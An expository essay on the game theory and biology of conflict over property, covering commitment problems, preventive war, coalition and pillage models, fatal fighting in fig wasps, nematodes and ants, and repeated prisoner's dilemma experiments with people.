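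Next year the rising farmer could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so he will accept nothing less from then on. That is worth 4.5 today. All the harvests together are worth 10, so the declining farmer can get at most 5.5 by keeping the peace, even if his neighbour hands over this year's entire harvest. He gets 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by attacking now. The rising farmer would promise to go on accepting a small share, but he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is stronger.

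In general, no series of short-term bargains can keep the peace if

(δp′ − p)/(1 − δ) > c₁ + δc₂,

where p and p′ are the rising side's chances of winning this period and next, c₁ is the declining side's cost of war and c₂ the rising side's. If the rising side's chances improve at all, this condition holds once δ is close enough to 1. With δ at 0.5, the farmers in the example would stay at peace. Baliga and Sjöström contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a δ close to 1 makes cooperation possible. The loser of a war drops out of their game, so for very patient players the value of eliminating a rival outweighs the one-time cost of fighting.

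A peace agreement can itself cause the shift in power. Rebels who give up their weapons for a share of government lose the strength that got them that share, and they may expect the government to take the share back later. Barbara Walter, whom the survey quotes, sees this as the main difference between negotiations to end a civil war and those between states, because states can keep their armies. A weak neighbour who offers to disarm in exchange for gentle treatment has the same problem as the rebels.

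Conceding part of a resource to a rival can also make him more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In their example, a side's chance of winning a war depends on how much it owns. Suppose that a rival holds a tenth of the disputed resource and that his chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times his share. The whole resource is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The rival would get 0.44 on average by fighting now, so he demands more than his tenth. But every concession improves his chances in a war, and he would still rather fight than accept any share below two-thirds. The owner would rather fight than give up more than 0.64, which is less than two-thirds, so they go to war.

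Fearon found a way out of this trap. The owner can hand over a small slice at a time, and each slice keeps the peace until the next. This works if the receiver can commit to peace for that short time and his strength grows smoothly with what he owns. It fails for patient rivals when a single slice, such as one with the only bridge into the valley, makes the receiver suddenly much stronger. If the receiver won't accept less than that slice, and the owner would rather fight than accept the consequences of giving it up, every equilibrium ends in war. Anything that would turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one is probably a slice of this kind.

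Even a successful bargain may leave the weaker farmer with very little. The strong farmer will not accept less than p(1 − d) − c(1 − δ) a year. This minimum approaches the entire harvest as he becomes certain to win and fighting uses up and destroys almost nothing. Tribute spares both farmers the losses of a war, but the weaker one keeps no more than the stronger one would expect to lose by fighting.

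### Striking first

In these examples the attacker did not fear an attack himself. Now suppose that either farmer could drive the other off, and that whoever strikes first has an advantage. Peace gives each of them half the harvest, which is worth 5 with δ at 0.9. A war destroys a tenth of every later harvest and costs each side 1. A farmer who strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time. If they strike together, each has an even chance. Their average payoffs are:

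| | neighbour stays peaceful | neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer stays peaceful** | 5.00 | 2.15 |
| **Farmer attacks** | 4.85 | 3.50 |

Each farmer does best if both stay peaceful. But if one sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack, he does better by attacking. His neighbour can make the same calculation, and may attack simply because he thinks the first farmer is worried. If δ were 0.95, striking first would be worth 10.7 and peace 10, so each would attack even if he were certain that the other would not.

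Baliga and Sjöström describe how this fear can spread among people who would all prefer peace. Suppose a few people would attack whatever others did, and nobody can tell who they are. Among the rest, those who mind war least attack for fear of meeting one of them. This raises the risk of meeting an attacker, so slightly more peaceful people attack too, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that the righteous had to suspect everyone because they couldn't identify the wicked. Talking beforehand or making a sacrifice to show goodwill may help, but in general only a binding treaty rules out the trap.

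A pre-emptive attack forestalls an attack expected very soon, whereas a preventive attack forestalls a later change in the balance of power. The weaker side may have reason for either if it sees a decisive contest coming. In a model by Bas and Coe, one side watches the other move through the stages of a weapons programme but can't see its progress clearly, and may attack if it believes the programme is nearly finished. A side about to gain a decisive lead may therefore be in most danger just before it does, because its rival will soon be unable to resist and has little to gain by waiting.

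But fear of a final war can sometimes make a boundary safer. Gurantz and Hirsch study an owner who thinks there is a small chance that his rival is bent on war. If no other kind of rival would ask for more land, the owner will take any demand as a sign that war is coming. He then does better to fight at once than to give up land that would strengthen his enemy. An ordinary rival can foresee this, so he doesn't ask. The owner's threat to fight over a small strip of land is credible because he would see losing it as a step towards losing everything. The threat deters a rival who would be worse off after a war, but not one strong enough to want war.

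### When peace can still hold

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, ask when rivals can keep the peace even though a war would settle their dispute for good. In their model, two equal groups in a small country both claim land that contains oil. Each has its own labour, which it can use to make butter or guns. In every period they choose how many guns to make and then negotiate. If they settle, they divide the land for that period and face the same dispute in the next. If they fight, the winner keeps all the land for ever, and neither group needs guns again. War destroys part of the land and labour available in that period, but not in later ones.

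War is always an equilibrium in this model. Neither group can prevent a war by offering to settle if the other is determined to fight, so a group that expects war does best to arm for it. Peace may also be an equilibrium, but it becomes harder to sustain the more the future matters.

Peace must first be better for both groups than war. Using Δ for δ/(1 − δ), Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that this is true at every oil price if the fraction of resources that survives a war is below

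φ̂(Δ) = ½[√(4 + Δ²) − Δ].

War must then destroy more than 38 per cent of the period's resources when δ is 0.5, more than 76 per cent when δ is 0.8, and more than 89 per cent when δ is 0.9. In the two-period model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 38 per cent was the most that would ever be needed. The figures here can be much higher, mainly because the damage lasts for only one period and the winner saves on guns in every later one.

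Even when both groups would be better off in peace, each may be tempted to cheat by arming for war while the other arms only for a negotiation. This is possible because they choose their guns at the same time. With δ at 0.5, and oil cheap enough that neither group runs out of labour for guns, the model's formulas give the cheating group about a 65 per cent chance of winning if war destroys nothing. If war destroys half of everything, its chance rises to about 76 per cent, because the other group has less reason to arm heavily for a negotiation.

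When the groups care little about the future, a more destructive war makes peace easier to sustain, as one might expect. When they care more about it, extra destruction can make peace harder to sustain at some oil prices, probably because it leaves the trusting group so lightly armed. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find that when the groups care more about the future, war is generally more likely to be the only equilibrium, even where peace would be better for both. They point out that this contrasts sharply with the usual lesson of the folk theorem.

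The price of oil matters because it determines what the land is worth. If oil is almost worthless, there is little to win, so the groups hardly arm. If it is extremely valuable, they put all their labour into guns whether they expect war or peace. War would still save labour in later periods, but that labour is worth little compared with the oil that fighting would destroy now. Peace can therefore be an equilibrium at very low and very high prices, as long as war destroys something. The danger of war is greatest at prices in between. For a country that exports oil, cheaper transport raises the price its producers receive, which can turn a peaceful dispute into a war. A further fall in transport costs may make peace possible again.

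The groups in this model trade only with the rest of the world, at prices neither can influence. A group that defeats its rival can go on selling oil abroad as before, so the results don't show whether trade between the two groups would protect the weaker one.

They also depend on the winner keeping the land permanently, an assumption that Garfinkel and Syropoulos admit is "not innocuous". Without it, the losing group could start another war later, so the winner would have to keep buying guns and might gain nothing by having fought. Garfinkel and Syropoulos have in mind a defeat that cripples the loser's organisation, its capacity to fight and possibly its will to do so. The losers in the model survive and keep their own labour, so a contest can be decisive without killing anyone on the losing side.

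## When the winner still has to live with others

A farmer who drives one neighbour off the land for good has nothing more to fear from him, but the other neighbours can still retaliate. Suppose the farmer trades with six neighbours, and each one's trade is worth 0.5 a year to him. Seizing one farm would bring him 2 a year more than trading with its owner, but the other five neighbours could refuse to trade with him from the next year on, and he would then lose 2.5 a year. Leaving the farm alone is at least as good as seizing it if 2.5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.8. (These numbers, like the others about farmers below, are only an illustration.) A higher δ favours restraint here because the loss of trade lasts as long as the gain, whereas with only two farmers it made a decisive attack more attractive.

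But the boycott deters him only if the other five can defend their own land. If he can beat each of them as easily as the first, he can respond to a boycott by seizing their farms too, since the land is worth more to him than the trade. So besides finding out what he did, the bystanders need the strength and the will to act on it.

### Punishment by strangers

In a large community, most of the people who could punish a cheat have never met him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* contrasts small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately and exclude anyone who misbehaves, with large groups, whose members know much less about one another's past. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) identifies two ways that people who keep changing partners can still sustain cooperation.

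In the first, each person knows only his own experience. Everyone respects property until somebody robs him, and after that he robs everyone he meets. Suppose four farmers pair off at random each autumn, with the payoffs of the earlier table: 3 each for mutual respect, 5 for a lone raider, 0 for his victim and 1 each for mutual raiding. One farmer raids his partner, and the next autumn both are raiders. One time in three they meet each other, and the other two farmers notice nothing. Otherwise each raids an innocent neighbour, and from then on all four raid every year. The prospect of this collapse deters the first raid if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for two farmers who always face each other. In a larger community the raiding takes longer to come back to the person who started it, so people have to be even more patient.

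This kind of punishment also depends on the victim to spread it. If a raid removes him for good and nobody else saw it, the other farmers carry on as before, so contagion does not deter a taker who can win decisively in secret.

Kandori's second arrangement gives each person a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a rule for revising it. A community with such labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome, as in the folk theorem. Suppose a raider has to wear an outlaw's mark for two autumns, during which anyone who meets him may rob him. If he resists, the two years start again. With δ at 0.8, he gains 2 by raiding and then loses 3 in each of the next two autumns, a loss worth 4.32 today. Those who rob him get 5 instead of 3, so they need no other reward for punishing him.

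For this to work, people must be able to see a stranger's mark before they deal with him, and he must not be able to hide or forge it. Whoever assigns the marks must hear about a raid even when the victim can't report it. They must also know whether the victim was an outlaw, because otherwise a farmer who robbed an outlaw would become one himself, and nobody would be willing to punish outlaws.

Labels are easier to remember than a full record of everyone's conduct, but they don't make anyone stronger. An outlaw who can beat all his neighbours one at a time loses nothing by being labelled. His neighbours can stop him only by fighting together, and then each has to consider what his own allies might do to him after they win.

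### Coalitions that survive their own victory

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, ask which groups can hold together when nobody can make a binding promise. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can permanently eliminate everyone else. Some of the survivors may then eliminate others under the same rule. If the survivors share everything in proportion to their power, each party wants as few partners as possible, but above all it wants to avoid being eliminated itself.

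Suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total of 12, so any pair could eliminate the third. But if A and B eliminated C, B would have 4 of the remaining 7 and could then eliminate A. A can foresee this and refuses to join B. For the same reason, neither A nor B will join C, so no pair forms and all three survive. The trio is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning a winning group in which no subgroup would eliminate the rest.

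The third party is safe because the other two distrust each other. But if all three had exactly the same power, two of them could eliminate the third and then live side by side, because neither would have more than half of the remaining power.

Adding D, with a power of 10, brings the total to 22, so D has just under half. D could win with the help of any one of the others, but would then be stronger than its ally and could eliminate it. Two allies would not be safe either, because even B and C have only 9 between them. Nobody who thinks ahead will therefore join D. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to eliminate D, and they know that they can live with one another afterwards. They eliminate D even though it is at least twice as strong as any of them.

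If D has 13 instead of 10, it has more than half of the new total of 25 and rules alone. The same rule gives these outcomes:

| Powers | Needed to win | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | more than 3.5 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | more than 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | more than 7 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | more than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | more than 12.5 | 13 |

The third row shows how much a party's safety depends on who else is present. The party with 5 is safe among three, but when a party with only 2 arrives, those with 3 and 4 gain a weaker partner. The three weakest then eliminate the strongest, and none of them can safely eliminate another.

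In the model, a party's advantage is decisive against everyone if it is stronger than all the others put together, which in this example means having a power of more than 12. With a power of 10, D could defeat any one or two of the others but would lose to all three together.

This threshold assumes that the stronger side always wins, that the winner loses nothing by fighting, and that the others can combine as soon as they need to. If they are slow to combine or can't communicate, a party can dominate them with much less than half the power. If the outcome of a war is uncertain, even a party with more than half may hesitate.

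Most rulers are below the threshold and need supporters. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of theory and evidence, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's own coalition among the internal dangers to dictators, in addition to protests and revolutions from outside. They also say that the wish to stay in office can explain why dictators give loyal people jobs that call for competence. If so, a ruler who still has to fear his allies governs worse as a result.

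### When wealth is power

The parties above keep the same power whatever they seize, but captured land can feed an army. *Pillage and Property* (Jordan 2006) studies pillage games, in which a coalition's power can depend on what its members own. Any coalition can rob any less powerful one at no cost and with certainty. In the simplest version, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, shows that this version has only two kinds of distribution that nobody can immediately overturn. Either one party owns everything, or two parties own half each. Anyone with more than half can take the rest, and anyone with less than half can lose their share to all the others acting together.

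An attack that succeeds today may leave some of the attackers open to attack tomorrow. Jordan therefore looks for a stable set of distributions. Pillage can't lead directly from one distribution in the set to another, but it can lead directly from any distribution outside the set to one inside. When wealth is power, the only stable set consists of the distributions in which every share is 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

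Suppose one farmer owns half the valley and two others own a quarter each. The large farmer and one small farmer could easily rob the other small one. But if the large farmer took any of the stolen land, he would own more than half the valley and could rob his ally next, so the ally won't help. If the ally took all of it, they would each own half and be safe from each other, but the large farmer would gain nothing. The ally would have to attack alone, and he is no stronger than his victim. The small farmers therefore keep their land.

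Three farmers with a third of the land each are less secure than two with half each. Two of them can rob the third farmer and divide his land equally. Each then has half, and neither can rob the other, so they don't need a binding promise. In the coalition model with powers 3, 4 and 5, the allies can't protect themselves this way because strength isn't transferred from the loser to the winners.

Jordan proves that a stable set contains only finitely many distributions, whatever determines power, and Saxton (2010) derives a limit on its size in *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games*. A valley can be divided in infinitely many ways, so nearly all divisions lie outside the set. An ordinary change, such as a good harvest on one farm, could therefore upset a balance that depends on exact shares.

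Jung adds separate regions to the game and lets parties combine their power only after they have gathered in the same one. This changes the stable set, and with four parties and two regions no stable set exists. But if everyone can foresee how the pillage will proceed, the stable distributions are the same with regions as without them. Distance then gives the weak no extra protection, because a coalition can rob its victims one region at a time.

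The need to preserve a balance of power can also keep land with someone who makes poor use of it. Suppose a neighbour could grow twice as much on a farm and would compensate the owner out of the larger harvest. The owner refuses because, once he has handed over the land, he may be too weak to make the neighbour pay. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) finds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient distribution. Under a broader notion of stability, called the legitimate set, the balance can support all of them for a large class of rules relating a group's power to its members and their wealth.

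### What the strong leave behind

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) remove coalitions. Their jungle has a fixed ranking of strength that everyone knows, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything in the process. Each person can consume only a limited amount. In one example there are as many houses as people, and each person can use only one. The strongest takes the house he likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of those that remain, and so on until the weakest gets the last house.

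Weaker people get only what stronger people don't want. If a harvest of 10 can be divided and each person can eat at most 4, the two strongest get 4 each, the third gets 2 and anyone weaker gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without a limit on consumption the strongest would take everything. They defend the limit as a fact about physical needs, but agree that it isn't plausible for people's desire for wealth. People may want great wealth for influence or status, and the model omits these motives.

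They also suggest another reading, in which the limit is on how much a person can protect. The weak would then keep what the strong could seize but not guard, and only until the strong found an easier way to guard it.

Under fairly standard assumptions, the jungle has exactly one equilibrium, and it is efficient in the economist's sense: nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Efficiency doesn't protect the weak, because a distribution in which one person owns everything can also be efficient. Rubinstein adds in his closing comments that when everyone knows who is stronger, a weaker person may hand over his goods without resisting, so the absence of fighting doesn't show that anyone respects property.

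Comparing the jungle with the coalition model shows how much the weak can gain by combining. If three parties have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest can take what it likes from the other two in the jungle, because it is stronger than each of them separately. Once coalitions are possible, the other two can stop it with their combined power of 7. To prevail against such a coalition, the strongest party must have more power than all the others combined.

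The jungle model also leaves out the incentive to produce, which gave the very strong player in Muthoo's model a reason to hold back. But a strong party that depends on its victims' future work may instead force them to work. Rubinstein mentions the long history of slavery in reply to the suggestion that labour differs from other goods.

### When bystanders have reason to worry

When a taker robs one neighbour, the others sometimes have good reason to be alarmed, even if they trust his intentions. If D, with a power of 10, eliminates A, then B and C have only 9 between them and can no longer stop D from doing as it pleases. B and C should defend A for their own sake, and since all three are needed to outweigh D, none can leave the fighting to the others. In a larger group, a member may hope that enough of the others will fight without him.

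This reason disappears if the victim adds nothing to the defence. Suppose a fifth party has no power, like the creatures Hume imagined living among us. A, B and C still have 12 against D's 10 if D robs it. The robbery weakens them only if D can turn what it takes into power.

Bystanders may also learn about the taker's intentions, but how much they learn depends on whom he robs. Suppose the villagers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a strong farmer would rob anyone, a 30 per cent chance that he would rob only newcomers, and a 50 per cent chance that he would rob nobody. If he robs an established villager, they can be sure that he would rob anyone. If he robs a newcomer, the chance that he would rob anyone rises only to 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. An established villager with a farm worth 10 would then lose 4 on average by doing nothing. If he would lose 5 by helping the others drive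 the robber out, he stays at home. If the victim had been another established villager, he would have helped, because he would have expected to lose the whole 10 otherwise.

A community can make the same distinction in how it labels people. One rule might make an outlaw of anyone who robs another person, while a different rule makes an exception for robbing newcomers. Under the second rule, an established villager gains nothing by punishing someone who robbed a newcomer, and might become an outlaw himself for attacking a man in good standing. The arrangement can therefore last even if everybody knows exactly what happened, and more information helps the newcomer only if robbing him counts as an offence.

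Bystanders who see the victim as belonging to a separate class may still be making a mistake. The taker may sincerely intend to rob only newcomers, but if the newcomers' strength helped restrain him, the villagers will then have to rely on his intentions. He may change his mind, or someone with other intentions may inherit his position.

The taker can also prevent an alliance against him if he can bind himself to stop. D, with a power of 10, is eliminated because nobody dares to join it. If D could make a promise it couldn't break, it could offer A, the weakest of the other three, a third of the total and keep two-thirds. A expects only a quarter from the alliance against D, since it has 3 of that alliance's 12 units of power. Together, A and D have 13 of the 22 units, enough to eliminate B and C. In this case, the ability to keep a promise makes it easier to rob B and C, to whom D promised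 nothing.

Even without a promise, D might win an ally by giving away some of its strength. If it gave 2.5 to C, both would have 7.5. Their combined 15 would be enough to eliminate A and B, and neither could then eliminate the other. Each would end with half of everything, whereas C could expect only 5/12 from joining A and B, and D would otherwise have lost everything. This works only if strength can be transferred, as weapons and land can but a natural talent can't.

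If D can neither bind itself nor share its strength, it may still try a surprise attack. If it eliminates A before the others combine against it, the robbery will alarm B and C, but with a combined strength of 9 against D's 10, they can no longer do anything about it. They would have had to act before D robbed anyone, when it was hardest to be sure that D intended to.

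## Animal contests in which a single fight is worth a lifetime

Animal contests can test these arguments without courts to restrain the contestants or any need to assume foresight. An animal that could breed many more times risks losing those chances when it fights over one territory or mate. If a single contest determines most of its lifetime reproduction, it has much less to lose by fighting. Natural selection should then favour dangerous fighting over respect for ownership.

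Animals and the farmers both hold back because of the future, but for different reasons. A farmer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma holds back because the neighbour he robs will punish him later. An animal may never meet the same rival again, but it still does better to hold back if a fight could kill it and it can breed elsewhere. If its future depends on winning, it has more reason to fight, as did the strong farmer who could take every later harvest.

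### What a fighter stands to lose

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger the survival of their species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this restraint by individual advantage instead. They proposed a "retaliator", which displays harmlessly and fights dangerously only if its opponent does. In *Game theory in biology* (2023), a review of fifty years of research, Leimar and McNamara think Cold War theories of deterrence probably inspired the idea. They conclude that dangerous fights occur where animals have little prospect of reproducing after the current contest, and that threats of retaliation are not the crucial factor.

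Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar worked out this argument in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), which compares the value of the contested resource with the value of the future. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, state the condition under which fatal fighting can arise as

Vₒ/V < 1 − r.

V is the reproduction an animal gains by winning, Vₒ is the reproduction it can expect outside this contest, and r is how closely the rivals are related, from 0 for unrelated animals to 1 for clones.

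A simple calculation gives the same condition. Suppose two equally strong strangers fight until one is dead. Each has an even chance of surviving with both the prize and its future, so fighting is worth (V + Vₒ)/2. Retreating is worth Vₒ, so fighting pays if V is greater than Vₒ. If the prize is worth 4 offspring and the future 10, fighting is worth 7 and retreating 10. If the prize is worth 10 and the future only 2, fighting is worth 6 and retreating 2. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

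Relatives are more likely to have inherited the same tendency to hold back. An animal that won't fight a relative therefore has an extra chance, r, of meeting a rival that won't fight either, in which case they share the prize, V. This adds rV/2 to the value of holding back. If the prize is worth 10 and the animal's future 6, strangers should fight, since fighting is worth 8 and holding back 6. For brothers, r = 0.5 raises the value of holding back to 8.5, so they should not fight.

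A weaker animal should fight a stranger if its chance of winning is above Vₒ/(V + Vₒ). This is the intruder's threshold from the Hawk-Dove game, except that the loser now loses its remaining future. With a prize of V = 10 and a future of Vₒ = 2, the animal breaks even with a one-in-six chance of winning. An animal with no future should fight however poor its chances.

In Enquist and Leimar's full model, contestants also learn about each other as they fight. Each exchange gives them a rough idea of which is stronger, and the fight ends when one gives up or dies. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers successfully fitted a version of this model to fights between male bowl and doily spiders, including whether a fight ended in a lethal injury or a retreat. The males fight over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find.

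More recent modelling supports the same idea for animals that live in groups. In *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, a simulation of how dominance evolves, fights became shorter and less damaging when animals had a much better chance of reproducing through an outside option.

### Animals that never become owners

The same reasoning casts doubt on the stability of the Bourgeois strategy of fighting as owner and giving way as intruder. It is stable if the prize is worth less than the cost of losing a fight, but Grafen points out that both values depend on what the rest of the population does. If others respect ownership, a territory is worth more, because whoever wins it can keep it for a long time. An animal without a territory also has less to lose, because it will breed only if it happens to find a vacancy. Respect for ownership therefore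 makes the condition for its own stability harder to meet, which Grafen calls the desperado effect.

Suppose a territory is worth 10 offspring over a lifetime and no animal can breed without one. If an animal that retreats has a 5 per cent chance of finding a vacancy later, retreating is worth 0.5 offspring on average. The animal does better to fight to the death whenever its chance of winning is above 5 per cent. If half of the animals that retreat eventually found a vacancy, fighting to the death would be better only when the chance of winning was above 50 per cent.

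Grafen's argument requires that territories last, that breeding depends on having one, and that vacancies are rare. Under these conditions, an intruder that will otherwise never breed should attack even when it will probably lose. An owner that is clearly stronger therefore can't rely on a display of strength to keep its territory, and has to win actual fights.

Differences other than ownership can also produce desperados. Grafen argues that animals have no reason to respect a rule once they are bound to be on its losing side for good. If larger adults always win, for example, the smallest adult will lose every dispute for the rest of its life. A rule that favours older animals doesn't have this problem, because a young animal that waits will one day be old. The reverse rule, in which the young win, fails because old animals won't get a later turn to win.

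This seems hard to reconcile with how often owners win. Grafen suggests that the way intruders look for a territory may mislead observers. To find out whether a place is vacant, an intruder has to provoke any owner into showing itself, and it leaves if one appears. Another intruder may test several owners before it attacks the weakest. An observer would then record many easy victories for owners and few serious fights, even though the serious fights decide who owns what.

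Desperate fights also kill animals, which changes the number of vacancies and the number of rivals for them. Kokko and colleagues include this feedback in their model, and respect for ownership can still evolve, so the desperado effect makes respect harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. They also reviewed the field evidence and found it inconclusive, because experiments often can't separate an animal's motivation to fight from the contest's outcome.

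### Where residents usually keep their place

The speckled wood butterfly is a good comparison because it probably meets none of Grafen's three conditions. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may be gone two hours later, new ones keep appearing, and some mating probably takes place elsewhere. A male that gives way loses little, so the Bourgeois strategy could be stable.

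N. B. Davies tested this in an experiment published in 1978. He netted a resident male, waited until another had moved into the patch, and released the first. The new resident always won after a brief encounter, as the Bourgeois strategy predicts.

Leimar and McNamara report that later work did not confirm this result. When a resident left a patch temporarily and another male moved in, the resident typically took it back after a contest in the air. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near the territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. The butterflies are therefore weak evidence for a convention of ownership, but they still fit the prediction about stakes, because none of their contests, brief or long, were fights to the death.

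Maynard Smith gave male lions as another example of the Bourgeois principle, since they settle disputes over receptive females in favour of the male already in possession. Grafen accepts the example because each dispute concerns only one female. Mating matters enormously to a lion, but he can lose one such dispute and still breed with other females.

### Fights to the death

Male fig wasps are much closer to the extreme where a single fight is worth a lifetime. In many species, the males have no wings, mate inside the fig where they developed, and die there after the winged females leave. Some have huge mandibles that can cut off a rival's limbs or head. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues describe armoured, wingless males that regularly fight to the death over females.

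The biologist William Hamilton thought that kinship might explain differences in fighting between species, with males fighting less where their rivals were brothers. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes his argument and a later comparison that found evidence against it. The comparison covered 25 species of fig wasp, with the average number of females per fig ranging from about 2 to more than 570. Researchers collected almost-ripe figs and scored the males' injuries after the females had left, from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 points for the worst wounds.

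After the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, closer kinship was not associated with lighter injuries (p = 0.33). Injuries were lighter in species with more females in each fig (p = 0.03), where a male who avoids a fight has many other chances to mate. The number of females accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation. The result for the share of males with severe injuries was weaker (p = 0.10 across all the species), so the comparison supports the prediction but is not conclusive.

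In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin treat fig wasps as an extreme case in which competition between relatives cancels the benefit of sparing a relative. When a male spares a brother, some of the matings that brother gets would otherwise have gone to their other brothers. The factor 1 − r in the condition for fatal fighting therefore overstates the effect of kinship when relatives compete only among themselves.

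In the nematode worm *Steinernema longicaudum*, the benefit of killing a rival depends on the generation. The worms infect an insect, kill it and breed in its body, which can produce up to 300,000 worms. Founding males usually meet few rivals, and a male that kills them may have all the founding females to himself. Males of later generations grow up among many competitors, including brothers, so they gain much less by killing one.

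In *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014) put pairs of male nematodes together in drops of insect blood for 24 hours. At least one male died in 58 per cent of 83 pairs of the founder type, but in 13 per cent of 96 pairs of the later-generation type. At most 3 per cent of males kept alone died.

Both types faced the same conditions in the drop, so the difference must come from how they had developed. This is evidence that selection has favoured killing in males whose early life usually leads to high-stakes fights, not that a worm compares the value of a fight with the value of its future.

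Most of the males had grown up alone, which may have made them more violent. But when founder males grew up together with females, about 55 per cent of the males in groups with at least two still died. In infected insects containing fewer than 50 males, an average of more than 20 per cent of the males were dead, and the proportion fell when there were more. In the drops, more rivals did not mean fewer deaths, possibly because the males had nowhere to go.

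Winning one of these fights rarely ends the competition. Zenner and colleagues also put founder males together in groups of 2 to 16, and within four days 38 of the 39 groups had at most one male left alive. In three groups of 32, nine males survived, but eight of them appeared injured. Unlike the farmer who has the valley to himself after one victory, a male can kill one rival and still be killed by the next.

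Some species of parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, respond to the stakes of a particular fight, and others don't. In *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, Ali, Avila and colleagues (2025) studied a species whose males live for only about five days and whose females mate only once. They repeated each test thirty times and found that males fought most severely when a virgin female was present. Kinship between the males made no detectable difference. Ali and colleagues warn that males may not meet often in the field, so fights could be rarer there than in the test containers.

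Males of another parasitoid wasp, *Melittobia australica*, kill most of their competitors. *Beyond sex allocation* reports that they fight no harder over virgin females than over mated ones, although virgins are worth more to them. One suggested explanation is that the males live so briefly and have so few chances to mate that they do best to fight every rival they meet. Selection can therefore produce a fixed habit of fighting that suits the usual stakes, even when a particular fight isn't worth winning.

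### Giving way without a future

At most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, so the queens fight to the death even though they are probably related. The ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* is an exception. When a colony loses its queen, the workers raise a few replacements, all full sisters, and usually the first to emerge takes over. Later queens have almost no other chance to reproduce, but they don't fight, and the workers eventually kill them. In experiments with two queens, the second didn't fight even when researchers had removed one of the first queen's mandibles so that she couldn't bite effectively.

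Cronin and Monnin explain this by adding a risk that both queens die. Full sister ants have a relatedness of 0.75, so a queen that gives way gets 0.75 of the colony's value through her sister's offspring. If she fights an equal and exactly one of them survives, she gets (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 on average. But if there is a chance d that both die, fighting is worth 0.875(1 − d), which is less than 0.75 when d is above one in seven.

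The workers may also influence the outcome, because they control how much food the later queens get as larvae. If Cronin and Monnin's explanation is right, a queen with no future of her own refrains from fighting because she benefits from the winner's success. In several other ant species, queens that found a nest together are usually unrelated and do fight.

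## Experiments with people and with language models

Natural selection adapts animals to the usual stakes of their contests, but only over many generations. People can respond within minutes, so experimenters can change how likely two people are to meet again and see whether they treat each other differently. One way is to use a random stopping rule, under which chance decides after each round whether the same pair will play another. Both players know the probability of another round, which serves as the discount factor, δ.

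### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Under the standard theory of repeated games, people should cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma as δ rises. Early tests gave mixed results. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, 19 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was about 0.1, 30 per cent when it was 0.5, and 36 per cent when it was about 0.9. The same researchers' 1983 experiment gave 18, 37 and 29 per cent. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, reports these figures and criticises both designs because the players faced the experimenter, who followed a fixed strategy, and their pay didn't rise in proportion to their points.

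Dal Bó's subjects played one another through computers and earned a dollar for every 200 points. He divided the subjects in each session into a red and a blue group and gave every player a new partner from the other group for each match, in an order that kept one match from influencing the next. Subjects cooperated 9 per cent of the time in games with only one round and 38 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4.

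A higher δ also makes games longer, and people might cooperate more in a long game even if they know when it will end. Dal Bó therefore ran other sessions with a fixed number of rounds, which was known to everyone and equal to the average length of the random games. In the last round of these fixed games, subjects cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. They also cooperated less in the first round than subjects in the random games did. As subjects gained experience, cooperation fell in the fixed games from a starting level above 20 per cent, while it rose in some of the random games.

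Dal Bó also used two similar sets of payoffs. In both, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10. If both cooperate, each gets 65 in the first set and 75 in the second; if both defect, each gets 35 in the first and 45 in the second. The farmers' threshold for steady respect is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54 with the first set and (100 − 75)/(100 − 45) = 0.45 with the second. So when the chance of another round was 1/2, patience could sustain cooperation only with the second set. Both players cooperated in almost 19 per cent of outcomes with that set and in less than 3 per cent with the first.

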